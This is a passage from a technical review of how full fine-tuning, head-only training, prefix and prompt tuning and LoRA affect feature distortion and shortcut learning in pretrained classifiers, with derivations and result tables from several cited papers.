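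Linearity seems a less serious restriction, because *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off in small networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and lose the benefit of pretraining. Training only the head prevents this but cannot learn a task that needs new features.

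### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on ten distribution shifts, all in image classification, using standard vision networks pretrained in several ways. They chose learning rates and other settings by in-distribution accuracy alone, as a developer without access to the shifted data would have to. The table gives their averages and a few individual results, as percentages.

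| Test | Full fine-tuning | Head only |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of ten datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| DomainNet, trained on sketches and tested on other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 kinds of animal | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Living-17 with a weaker pretrained network | 71 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the training distribution | 92.3 | 82.7 |

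Head-only training scored 2.2 points lower than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 6.9 points higher on shifted ones. It did better on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data as closely as possible. The theory predicts both these exceptions and the result with the weaker network, where full fine-tuning did better.

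Most of the average lead comes from DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet, where training only the head beat full fine-tuning by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven datasets, the lead averages only 1.2 points. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning also did worse on images like those in training, possibly because the training set was small, so the shift accounts for only part of its deficit there.

Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data raised full fine-tuning's accuracy to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% of head-only training. This fits the theorem, which holds at every point in training and so rules out early stopping as a fix.

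They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features in Living-17. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of shifted images moved less, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data do not move at all, but here the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Real images of unfamiliar animals still have much in common with the training images, so the experiment only approaches the extreme case that the theorem describes. The distances are therefore weaker evidence for the theory's mechanism than the accuracy results are for its predictions.

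### Why features move in a language model

*Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a talk for language researchers, extends the argument to models such as BERT and to other ways of training only part of a network, including prefixes (continuous prompts), but its abstract gives no results on text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) describes a mechanism that applies to language models.

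Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights, which makes it possible to calculate how a training step on one text affects another. Let $g_0(x)$ be the vector of a text $x$ before full fine-tuning and $g_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)$ its vector afterwards. In this approximation,

$$g_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-g_0(x)=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}K(x,x_i)\,V_0^{\top}\delta_i$$

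where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the $N$ training texts. The error $\delta_i$ is the correct label of text $x_i$, written as a vector of ones and zeros, minus the probabilities that the classifier predicts at the start. $V_0$ is the starting head, which translates this error into a direction in which the features should move. The kernel $K(x,x_i)$ measures how much a change of weights made for $x_i$ also moves the vector of $x$.

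For a linear backbone, the kernel reduces to the inner product of $x$ and $x_i$. This is zero for an input orthogonal to all the training data, so training does not change its features, as in the theorem. In a language model, the kernel need not be zero. A film review and a camera review share many words and most of their grammar, and the same weights process both, so training on one can change the vector of the other, for better or worse.

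The formula also explains why a random head causes so much movement. Its predictions are little better than guesses, so the errors $\delta_i$ are large for nearly every training text. These errors start changing the backbone before the head has learned to use the existing features.

The size of the head also affects how much the features change during fine-tuning. The movement of the features grows in proportion to the size of $V_0$, while the resulting change in the classifier's output grows with the square of that size. With a large head, a small movement of the features is therefore enough to correct the output. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the features. Head-only training tends to produce large heads, because it has no other way to make the predictions more confident. On Amazon reviews, it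 raised the norm of the head from 0.95 to 120, while full fine-tuning left the norm almost unchanged. Training the head first gives fine-tuning a better starting direction, and the larger head may be a further advantage.

The formula covers only a single gradient step over the training data, and it holds only if the weights stay close to their pretrained values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning doesn't always keep them that close. Their upper bound on how far the weights can move keeps growing with training time unless training penalises distance from the pretrained weights. The penalty makes the bound level off and keeps the fine-tuned model closer to its linear approximation. The kernel formula therefore explains how the features start to change better than it predicts where they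 end up after ordinary fine-tuning.

### A test on sentiment data

Tomihari and Sato also compared the methods on text from new domains. They trained RoBERTa-base on 3,000 Amazon reviews with three labels and tested it on three other sentiment datasets, including tweets (SemEval) and sentences from film reviews (SST-5). Besides the two main methods, they tried LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices and trains small corrections to some of them. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

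| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Head only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 88.66 | 83.04 | 86.05 |
| DynaSent | 44.33 | 42.69 | 46.70 |
| SemEval | 52.20 | 50.04 | 55.29 |
| SST-5 | 72.52 | 56.81 | 72.88 |

Head-only training did worse than full fine-tuning on the original dataset and on all three shifted ones. The gap was about two points on DynaSent and SemEval, not much more than the variation between runs of full fine-tuning. On SST-5 it was almost 16 points, far too large to be noise. These results did not repeat the image experiments' pattern of a small loss on familiar data and a larger gain elsewhere.

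Measurements of the features suggest why. Full fine-tuning moved the vectors of the shifted texts 87 to 95% as far as those of Amazon reviews. It also seems to have made positive, neutral and negative sentences easier to tell apart, even in domains that the training data did not contain. Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between classes with the spread within each class, rose on all three shifted datasets, going from 16.9 to 22.6 on SST-5.

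One of the theorem's assumptions probably fails here, so the result doesn't contradict it. The frozen features of RoBERTa-base do not seem good enough for a linear head. On SST-2, such a head reached 86.3% in-distribution, against 92.4% for full fine-tuning. On RTE, a small inference dataset with two labels, it reached 57.7%, against 74.7%. Full fine-tuning can gain more by changing features like these than it risks losing by distorting them, as with the weaker network on Living-17.

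Kumar and colleagues expect the advantage of head-only training to grow as pretrained features improve. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so one experiment with its base version can't show whether this holds for newer language models. LoRA changed the features less than full fine-tuning did and was slightly more accurate on every shifted dataset, although the differences are within or near the variation between runs. So limiting changes to the backbone may help even where freezing it completely does harm.

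*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) reports that fine-tuning damages general features that help a system recognise inputs from a different distribution, an effect these accuracies do not measure. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews could become better at labelling them but worse at detecting that a product review is a different kind of text.

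### Why the theorem does not cover shortcuts

None of these experiments included a planted shortcut, and the theorem doesn't assume one. It concerns directions absent from training, whereas a word like "performances" appears in training with a misleading relation to the label. To apply the theorem to shortcuts, we need to know what it requires of the frozen features.

If the backbone's features encode the reviewer's opinion and nothing about the cue, the head cannot use the cue, and freezing the backbone prevents training from adding it to the features. This explanation depends entirely on the assumption of good features, but a general language model encodes a great deal about a text, including which words it contains.

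Suppose instead that the backbone records both the opinion and the cue, and that the two always rise and fall together in the training data. A head could then fit the training data equally well using the opinion, the cue, or any split between them. Kumar and colleagues exclude this situation from their comparison of the two methods. They require $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_\star,S)\neq 0$, where $R_\star$ is the space that the ideal feature weights span, which means that the training data must vary along every direction in that space. When opinion and cue always move together, the training data never vary along the difference between them, so the condition fails. They call the condition mild because a randomly chosen training space satisfies it, but a training space with a perfect shortcut is not random.

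Most shortcuts are less extreme. In Chew and colleagues' Amazon data, "book" occurs only in positive reviews, but many positive reviews do not contain it. Training data of this kind can satisfy the condition. Under the theorem, training only the head then generalises better for a different reason. The true answers are an exact linear function of the ideal features, so with perfect features, training the head can recover the correct weights without relying on the cue.

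Real frozen features capture opinions imperfectly, so the head can lower its training loss by using a cue that compensates for their errors. The theorem's upper bound on the head's error is then proportional to $\epsilon$, and it grows quickly when the training data vary little along some feature direction, as they do when counterexamples are rare. A head trained on mediocre features with few counterexamples can therefore learn the shortcut without contradicting the theorem.

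## Tuning only continuous prompts: what they can and cannot change

Head-only training satisfies premise 2 because it cannot change the representation to fit a shortcut. Prompt tuning, however, can change what the frozen backbone computes from a text, and how much it can change depends partly on where the trained vectors enter the network.

### From input prompts to prefixes at every layer

In the simplest version, by Lester and colleagues, the prompt vectors enter only at the input, and the frozen network processes them with the text's own vectors as if they were all one text. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each number in the prompt would affect the probability of the correct label word, and each training step updates only the prompt. After 30,000 steps with 32 examples each, the same prompt goes in front of every new text.

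It can be hard for a prompt to override what a model learned in pretraining. T5 was first trained to fill gaps in text, and its outputs always began with a special marker. When only the prompt was tuned, several mid-sized T5 models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks and scored 0% on them. Some further pretraining on ordinary text fixed the problem.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds trainable vectors at every layer. These vectors act on each layer directly, whereas a prompt added only at the input affects the upper layers through the lower ones. Li and Liang found that training the vectors directly was unstable, so they used a large auxiliary network to generate them from a smaller set of numbers. The network is not needed after training.

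Prefix vectors are the same for every text. In a network like T5's encoder, where every position can attend to every other, an input prompt's vectors are the same for every text only at the first layer. From the second layer on, the vectors at the prompt's positions also contain information about the text.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, adapted prefixes to classification and added a randomly initialized head. Chew and colleagues used this variant. Prompts at the input alone had worked poorly on medium-sized models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, RoBERTa-large scored 62.3% with input-only prompts, 84.8% with P-tuning v2 and 86.9% with full fine-tuning. Prompts in the upper layers mattered most. On RTE, prompts in only the top eight of BERT-large's 24 layers did almost as well as prompts in all of them.

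The number of trained values differs widely between these versions. Each token vector in the largest T5 model has 4,096 numbers, which gives the 20,480 for a prompt of five vectors. With a prefix, each position needs two vectors per layer, a key and a value, whose roles the next part explains. For 40 positions in RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the count is

$$40\times 12\times 2\times 768=737{,}280$$

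| Method on RoBERTa-base, two labels | Trained values |
|---|---|
| Linear head only | 1,538 |
| 40 prompt vectors at the input | 30,720 |
| 40 prefix positions at every layer | 737,280 |
| The same prefix with a linear head, as in P-tuning v2 | 738,818 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 125 million |

P-tuning v2 trains about 0.6% as many parameters as full fine-tuning but 480 times as many as a linear head, so the small percentage is a poor reason to expect it to behave like head-only training.

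### What one added vector does to attention

A transformer updates each token's vector partly by mixing in information from other tokens. For the token it is processing, an attention head computes a query. It also computes a key and a value for every token in the text. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value counts in the output. If $s_{ij}$ is the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$, and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$, the attention weights and the output are

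$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}},\qquad t_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Now add one prefix position with its own key and value, and call its match with the query $s_{ip}$ and its value $v_p$. The denominator gains one term, and the prefix takes the share

$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{s_{ip}}}{e^{s_{ip}}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

All the original weights shrink by the same factor, so that

$$a'_{ij}=(1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij},\qquad t'_i=(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i+\lambda_i\,v_p$$

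He, Ma and colleagues derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) to compare prefixes with other ways of tuning a few parameters. Petrov, Torr and Bibi used it in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) to show that a prefix cannot change how a layer divides its attention among the tokens of the text, and can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction.

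Suppose a text has two tokens and $e^{s_{ij}}$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Their attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a prefix with $e^{s_{ip}}=4$ gives the prefix a weight of 0.5 and reduces the tokens' weights to 0.375 and 0.125, so the first token still has three times the weight of the second.

The prefix can still change the final label under this constraint. Suppose the two original tokens have values of 1 and −1, where positive numbers favour a positive label, and the output without the prefix is 0.5. If the prefix has a value of −1, the output becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. The output now favours a negative label, although the ratio between the original tokens has not changed.

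The prefix's share of attention is never exactly zero, so even an untrained prefix changes the output unless its value equals the original output. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a technical report written with an AI model, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore class prefix tuning as an extension of the network, separate from methods that change its weights.

When a prefix has several positions, the layer mixes a weighted average of their values into its output. Each attention head in RoBERTa-base uses 64-dimensional vectors, so a prefix of 40 positions could shift the head's output along up to 40 of 64 independent directions.

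### How a prompt can respond to a shortcut word

The share $\lambda_i$ depends on the query, which depends on the token that the layer is processing. A prefix can therefore affect some words much more than others. In the following invented case, the terms $e^{s_{ij}}$ of the original tokens sum to 4 for both words, the original output is 0.2, and the prefix has a value of −1.

| Token being processed | $e^{s_{ip}}$ for the prefix | Prefix's share | New output |
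|---|---|---|---|
| movie | 36 | 0.9 | −0.88 |
| plot | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

One trained vector is enough here to detect "movie" and push the result towards a negative label. Another could detect "book" and push the result towards a positive one. In the biased Amazon data of Chew and colleagues, a prefix containing these vectors would lower the training error, and there would be no counterexamples to raise it.

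The formula permits this behaviour, but trained prefixes may not make much use of it. Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention across a prefix's positions stayed nearly constant from input to input. They suspect that each vector has to both attract attention and set the direction of the push. That conflict should be milder in Li and Liang's version and in P-tuning v2, which train keys and values separately. Petrov and colleagues also didn't use training data with a planted shortcut. Such data would more strongly favour a prefix that treats words differently.

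The share of attention that a prefix receives also depends on the length of the text. If every position matched the query equally well, 40 prefix positions would receive half of the attention in a 40-token comment and a tenth in a 360-token review. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can alter a language model's attention patterns considerably, and that longer prefixes alter them more. This is compatible with the limit that Petrov and colleagues derived, because that limit concerns the ratios within one layer whose inputs have not changed.

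In the next layer, the inputs have changed. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let $\mu$ be the value that the prefix mixes in at the first layer, and let $H$ be the fixed matrix that the second layer uses to match queries with keys. Without the prefix, the match between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is $t_i^{\top}Ht_j$, up to a constant factor. With it, the match becomes

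$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

The third term can draw attention to a particular token $j$. Suppose two tokens have original matches of 1.10 and 0, which again give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and every share is 0.5. The first two terms are then the same for both tokens, so they cancel out. If $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ is 0 for the first token and 5.49 for the second, the second token's match is now 1.10 higher than the first's (0.25 × 5.49 − 0.25 × 1.10). The weights become 0.25 and 0.75, so a prefix in one layer has reversed the ratio in the next.

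However, the prefix does not change $H$. Each new term compares at most one of the two tokens with the fixed vector $\mu$, whereas full fine-tuning can change how the layer compares the tokens with each other. This restriction should matter less for a single-word shortcut than for word overlap, which depends on comparing two sentences. Even for overlap, the restriction may offer little protection, because a pretrained model has probably already learned to match repeated words.

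### Selecting old skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the limits of prefix-tuning on small transformers that processed sequences of digits. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but tuning a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. The new task required the model to attend to the largest digits first, and the prefix could not make it do so.

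Another model had learned four tasks (sorting in either direction, and adding one or two to each digit) and performed one of them at random. Prefixes made it perform whichever task the researchers wanted, with 90 to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same pretraining, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one, but only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs. A lack of parameters alone does not explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained values stayed at 0%.

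These results suggest that a prefix mainly selects and combines skills from pretraining. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this holds for large language models. They called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in their first version, but "potentially less expressive" in the revised abstract. In a follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) argue that prompts can in principle make some pretrained transformers approximate a very broad class of functions.

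The limit on new skills offers less protection against shortcut learning than it might appear to. A language model already represents which words a text contains, so to rely on the word "movie", a prompt only has to connect an existing feature to a label. A prompt can also learn simple facts about the training labels. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the prefixes apparently learned which label was most common, though they did barely better than always guessing it. Freezing the weights doesn't make predictions stable either. In an example from *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022), changing one letter in "remember" changed a prefix-tuned model's prediction from positive to negative.

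### When a prompt recovers a label that a head cannot

Prompts can also make the intended feature easier to read. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, prove this for a simplified model of text, a hidden Markov model. Each text has an underlying sequence of hidden states $H_0,H_1,\ldots$, which we can think of as what the writer is doing at each point. A state depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the current state. The columns of a matrix $W$ give the token probabilities for each state.

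The correct label depends on what the text reveals about the first hidden state:

$$F^{\star}(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ \mu^{\top}P[H_0\mid x]\ge 0,\ \text{ and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector of weights, one per state, and is unrelated to the $\mu$ in the attention example. Wei and colleagues assume that pretraining has worked perfectly, so the frozen model gives the exact probability of a missing token given all the others. A linear head takes only these token probabilities as input and has to recover the label from them.

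It can do so if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, meaning that no hidden state's token probabilities are a weighted combination of those of other states, and if the hidden states meet some regularity conditions. The model's prediction for a missing token is $W$ times the probabilities of the hidden states at that position. With independent columns, a linear operation can undo this multiplication, and further linear operations lead back to $H_0$ and the label. But independence requires at least as many different tokens as hidden states, which Wei and colleagues consider unrealistic for natural language.

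A small example, which leaves out the transitions between states, shows what goes wrong without independence. Suppose there are only two words, "good" and "bad", and three states. The probability of "good" is 0.8 in praise, 0.2 in blame and 0.6 in plot summary. The task is to decide whether praise is more probable than blame.

| | Praise | Blame | Plot summary | Predicted "good", no prompt | Predicted "good", prompt excludes plot |
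|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A (correct label: positive) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Text B (correct label: negative) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Without a prompt, the frozen model gives the same prediction for both texts, so no head can tell them apart. A prompt that rules out plot summary rescales the probabilities of praise and blame to add up to 1. The predictions then differ, and a head with a threshold of 0.5 labels both texts correctly.

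The theorem for prompts likewise requires the columns of $W$ to be independent only for a set of essential states, which must include every state that affects the label. A trained vector in front of the text acts like an invented word that is compatible with only some hidden states, so it removes the others from the prediction. It does this through the transition from one state to the next, so the essential states must also be exactly those reachable in one step from some set of states.

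Wei and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small BERT-like model on artificial texts with ten symbols and 4 to 30 hidden states. A prompt of 20 vectors with a linear head beat the head alone in every setting, especially with more than ten states. They also studied texts with a lasting hidden memory, which could store a sentence's subject, location or sentiment. Because information in the memory affects many tokens, a head that can attend to selected parts of the text can recover it under weaker conditions. In simulations of these texts, such a head reached nearly 100% accuracy without a prompt.

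*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes prompts in a similar way. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which weighs the possible sources of a text by the evidence so far, and a prompt as additional evidence. It also derives criteria for when no prompt can solve a task optimally and training has to change the weights.

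### Biased labels and premise 2

Wei and colleagues assume in their theorems that every label is correct. They prove that a suitable prompt and head exist, but not that training on biased examples will find them. The result also applies to shortcuts. If the training labels follow a hidden state for "mentions a film" instead of the reviewer's opinion, we can choose $\mu$ to describe that rule. Under the same conditions, some prompt and head will compute it perfectly, and the prompt may do so by removing information about the opinion. The weaker conditions for prompts therefore allow them to recover more labelling rules, whether intended or not.

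Premise 2 does not hold for prompt tuning as it does for head-only training, because the representation of a text changes even though the weights stay fixed, and biased training data can influence how it changes. Prompts cannot change how a layer compares tokens. This limit may keep the change in representation smaller than under full fine-tuning, but it does not rule out single-word shortcuts. To measure the change directly, researchers would have to compare each word's neighbours before training with its neighbours when the trained prompts are in place.

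## Robustness gained and accuracy lost in direct comparisons

A prompt can learn to react to a shortcut word, but only experiments can show whether it does. Chew and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base in several ways on the same deliberately biased data, in which "book", "movie" and "people" each occurred with only one label. They measured robust accuracy on a random sample of the original test data, keeping only texts that contained at least one of these words. The table gives means over three random seeds, in percent, with gaps in percentage points.

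| Training | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Gap | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | −42.4 | 86.5 | 50.3 | −36.2 |
| Frozen backbone | 89.5 | 77.3 | −12.2 | 75.3 | 70.3 | −5.0 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | −1.3 | 82.5 | 78.2 | −4.3 |
| Penalty on output changes | 92.9 | 85.7 | −7.2 | 78.9 | 73.4 | −5.5 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3 | 91.3 | −4.0 | 84.8 | 80.9 | −3.9 |
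| Head retrained on 5% of the unbiased data | 93.6 | 83.1 | −10.5 | 86.3 | 75.0 | −11.3 |
| Head retrained on all the unbiased data | 93.4 | 88.9 | −4.5 | 85.9 | 78.0 | −7.9 |
| Full fine-tuning on unbiased data only | 94.8 | 95.6 | +0.8 | 85.2 | 82.2 | −3.0 |

The two penalised versions train every weight but add a cost for moving away from the pretrained model. The retrained heads follow deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, which fine-tunes the whole model on biased data and then retrains only the head on unbiased data. (For the 5% version on Amazon, the paper prints a gap of −9.5, but its own accuracies give −10.5.)

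On both datasets, full fine-tuning had the highest biased accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. A classifier can have a robust accuracy near 50% without guessing, because one that labels every review containing "book" as positive is still right whenever the reviewer liked the book.

Robust accuracy therefore averages over texts in which the word and the label still agree and texts in which they conflict. Chew and colleagues do not report the two separately, but we can estimate them roughly by assuming that each kind makes up half of the robust test and that accuracy on the agreeing half equals the biased accuracy. Full fine-tuning would then get 2 × 53.3 − 95.7 = 10.9% of the conflicting Amazon reviews right, against 65.1% for the frozen backbone and 91.6% for prompt tuning. On Jigsaw the estimates are 14.1%, 65.3% and 73.9%. Under these assumptions, the drop from biased accuracy to accuracy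 on conflicting texts is twice the published drop from biased to robust accuracy.

### The frozen backbone and the prompts compared

Prompt tuning was more accurate than the frozen backbone on all four tests. Unlike a head, a prompt can change a text's representation, but this extra freedom to adapt did not increase reliance on the shortcut here. One possible reason is the mechanism that Wei, Xie and Ma describe, in which a prompt makes the intended feature easier for the head to use. If the head can already detect the reviewer's opinion, relying on the word "movie" improves its predictions less. The experiment is compatible with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

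The unbiased model's gaps, +0.8 points on Amazon and −3.0 on Jigsaw, give a baseline for how much the tests differ in difficulty. Relative to this baseline, the frozen backbone fell short by 13.0 points on Amazon and 2.0 on Jigsaw, and prompt tuning fell short by 2.1 on Amazon and 1.3 on Jigsaw. This adjustment assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for weak and strong classifiers, which may not be true.

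The frozen backbone's representation did not change, so its head must have learned the Amazon shortcut from features that were already there. The evidence that the head learned a shortcut is much weaker on Jigsaw, where the frozen classifier's main problem is that it recognises toxicity poorly in general. The version with a penalty on weight changes beat it by 9.5 points on the biased test and 10.6 on the robust one. Ranking the methods by their gaps alone would put the frozen backbone almost level with prompt tuning on Jigsaw (−5.0 and −4.3), even though prompt tuning was 7.9 points more accurate on the robust test.

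Chew and colleagues give no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of one or two points is more than noise. Their paper grew out of Chew's master's thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (2023), which reports an earlier set of results that can serve as a rough check. The thesis and paper figures differ by at most 0.2 points for the frozen backbone and for prompt tuning, and by about two points on Jigsaw for the penalty on output changes. The two sets may share some runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication would be.

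### How to measure the accuracy cost

The accuracy lost by freezing is better measured against a model trained on unbiased data than against full fine-tuning, because some of full fine-tuning's biased accuracy comes from the shortcut that the defence is meant to remove. The frozen backbone's biased accuracy is 6.2 points lower than full fine-tuning's on Amazon and 11.2 lower on Jigsaw, while prompt tuning's is 1.5 and 4.0 lower. The model trained on unbiased data, without the shortcut, also scored below full fine-tuning, by 0.9 points on Amazon and 1.3 on Jigsaw.

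| Method | Loss against full fine-tuning on biased data | Loss against full fine-tuning on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, Amazon | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Frozen backbone, Jigsaw | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| Prompt tuning, Amazon | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Prompt tuning, Jigsaw | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The figures in the right-hand column may still be too low, because the frozen classifier also got some biased test examples right by relying on the planted words. A better measurement would train and test both the frozen and the fully fine-tuned classifier on unbiased data, but Chew and colleagues trained only the fully fine-tuned one that way. The frozen classifier relied on the planted words mostly on Amazon, so freezing probably lowers accuracy there by somewhat more than 5.3 points.

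Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. Let $s$ be the share of incoming texts in which a shortcut word appears but no longer predicts the label, and assume that each method keeps its biased accuracy on the rest. If a method loses $c$ points of biased accuracy compared with full fine-tuning and gains $g$ points of robust accuracy, its overall accuracy is higher when

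$$s>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

Here $c$ must be the accuracy lost relative to full fine-tuning on biased data, because a shortcut does improve accuracy as long as it holds. For the frozen backbone on Amazon, $c=6.2$ and $g=77.3-53.3=24.0$, so the break-even point is 6.2/30.2, or about 21%.

| Method | Points lost ($c$) | Points gained ($g$) | Break-even share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, Amazon | 6.2 | 24.0 | 21% |
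| Frozen backbone, Jigsaw | 11.2 | 20.0 | 36% |
| Prompt tuning, Amazon | 1.5 | 39.6 | 4% |
| Prompt tuning, Jigsaw | 4.0 | 27.9 | 13% |

By these rough figures, freezing the backbone improves overall accuracy on Jigsaw only if more than a third of all comments contain a broken shortcut, which seems a lot for one word. Prompt tuning improves it at a much lower share. Someone who runs a toxicity filter might still accept a large loss of accuracy on other comments to stop it from flagging every comment that mentions a particular group.

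The break-even points also assume a perfect shortcut, the only kind for which Chew and colleagues report accuracies. If the training data contained counterexamples, a fully fine-tuned model would presumably rely less on the word. The robustness gained by freezing would then shrink while most of the accuracy loss remained, so the break-even share would rise.

### What the retrained heads reveal

The results with retrained heads partly support both sides of the dispute over premise 1. Full fine-tuning on biased data lowered robust accuracy on Amazon by 42.3 points compared with training on unbiased data. Retraining the head on all the unbiased data recovered 35.6 of those points, and 27.7 of the 31.9 lost on Jigsaw. The fine-tuned backbone must therefore still have contained most of what a head needs to judge opinion or toxicity, much as Kirichenko and colleagues claim. The unrecovered 6.7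 and 4.2 points are consistent with Chew and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning damages the features.

Chew and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that their family of methods, which includes the frozen backbone, is clearly more robust than retraining the head. The penalty on weight changes beat both retrained heads on both datasets. Prompt tuning beat them easily on Amazon, but on Jigsaw it was only 0.2 points ahead of the head retrained on all the unbiased data. The frozen backbone was less robust than both heads. Even the head retrained on 5% of the unbiased data, at most 2,500 texts, had higher robust accuracy, by 5.8 points on Amazon and 4.7 on Jigsaw, and higher biased accuracy too.

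The comparison is uneven because the retrained heads were trained on unbiased labels and the frozen classifier was not. A developer with no unbiased data cannot retrain a head this way but can still freeze the backbone. For a developer with even a small unbiased sample, these results suggest fine-tuning first and then retraining the head on that sample. The table does not include a head trained on the frozen pretrained backbone with the same unbiased data. That result would show directly whether biased fine-tuning improved or degraded the features.

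### Training time and the shape of the head

The methods differed in training length as well as in what they froze. Full fine-tuning and the two penalised versions ran for 6 epochs, or passes through the training data, while the frozen backbone ran for 20 and prompt tuning for 100. Methods that train fewer values often need more passes, so equal numbers would not have been fairer. However, prompt tuning's longer training could explain part of the difference between it and the frozen backbone.

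Chew's thesis gives 6 epochs for the frozen backbone and the paper gives 20, but the accuracies are almost the same. Either the 14 extra epochs made hardly any difference, or one of the two descriptions is wrong. If the extra epochs made hardly any difference, even more training would probably not have closed the gap to prompt tuning, at least with the same settings.

The penalised versions had another advantage. Unlike the frozen backbone, they need a weight for the penalty, and Chew and colleagues tried seven values between 1 and 20,000 on Amazon before settling on 15,000. They justify large values by the gain in robust accuracy, which a developer with only biased data couldn't observe. They then used the same value on Jigsaw, where the penalty on weight changes also did well, so the choice at least carried over to a second dataset.

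It is also uncertain whether the frozen classifier's head was linear. Chew and colleagues call the method linear probing, but they used pretrained models from the Hugging Face library. In that library's standard RoBERTa classifier, the head passes the text's vector through an additional layer of 768 units with a nonlinear tanh function before an output layer computes the label scores. The source code documentation nevertheless describes the head as "a linear layer". According to an answer in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, BERT has a similar layer and the library copies the arrangement for other models.

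The paper doesn't specify the head's layers. If the classifier was the standard one, the number of trained values on the frozen backbone was

$$(768\times 768+768)+(768\times 2+2)=592{,}130$$

instead of the 1,538 of a linear head. That is not far below the 737,280 values of the prefix, so the advantage of prompt tuning would have little to do with the number of trained values. A head with a hidden layer can also combine features in ways that a linear head cannot, including ways that make a shortcut easier to use. The theory of Kumar and colleagues, which assumes a linear head, would then not apply directly to the frozen row.

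### Other language models

These accuracies all come from RoBERTa-base. Chew and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with BERT and with DeBERTaV3, a model of similar size with a newer architecture and pretraining task. Restricting the backbone helped all three models, and under the same restriction, the gaps were smaller for models with better pretrained representations. This suggests that the defence works better with a better backbone, although three models of similar size are limited evidence for a trend.

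Larger models can learn shortcuts in the same way when fine-tuned. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a large language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. Given Spanish prose or English code, the model classified the text by language. This is a harder case than "movie", which appears in only some reviews, because every training example carried the misleading cue. The result doesn't show whether a frozen model would have picked the intended feature.

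### Prompt tuning on new domains

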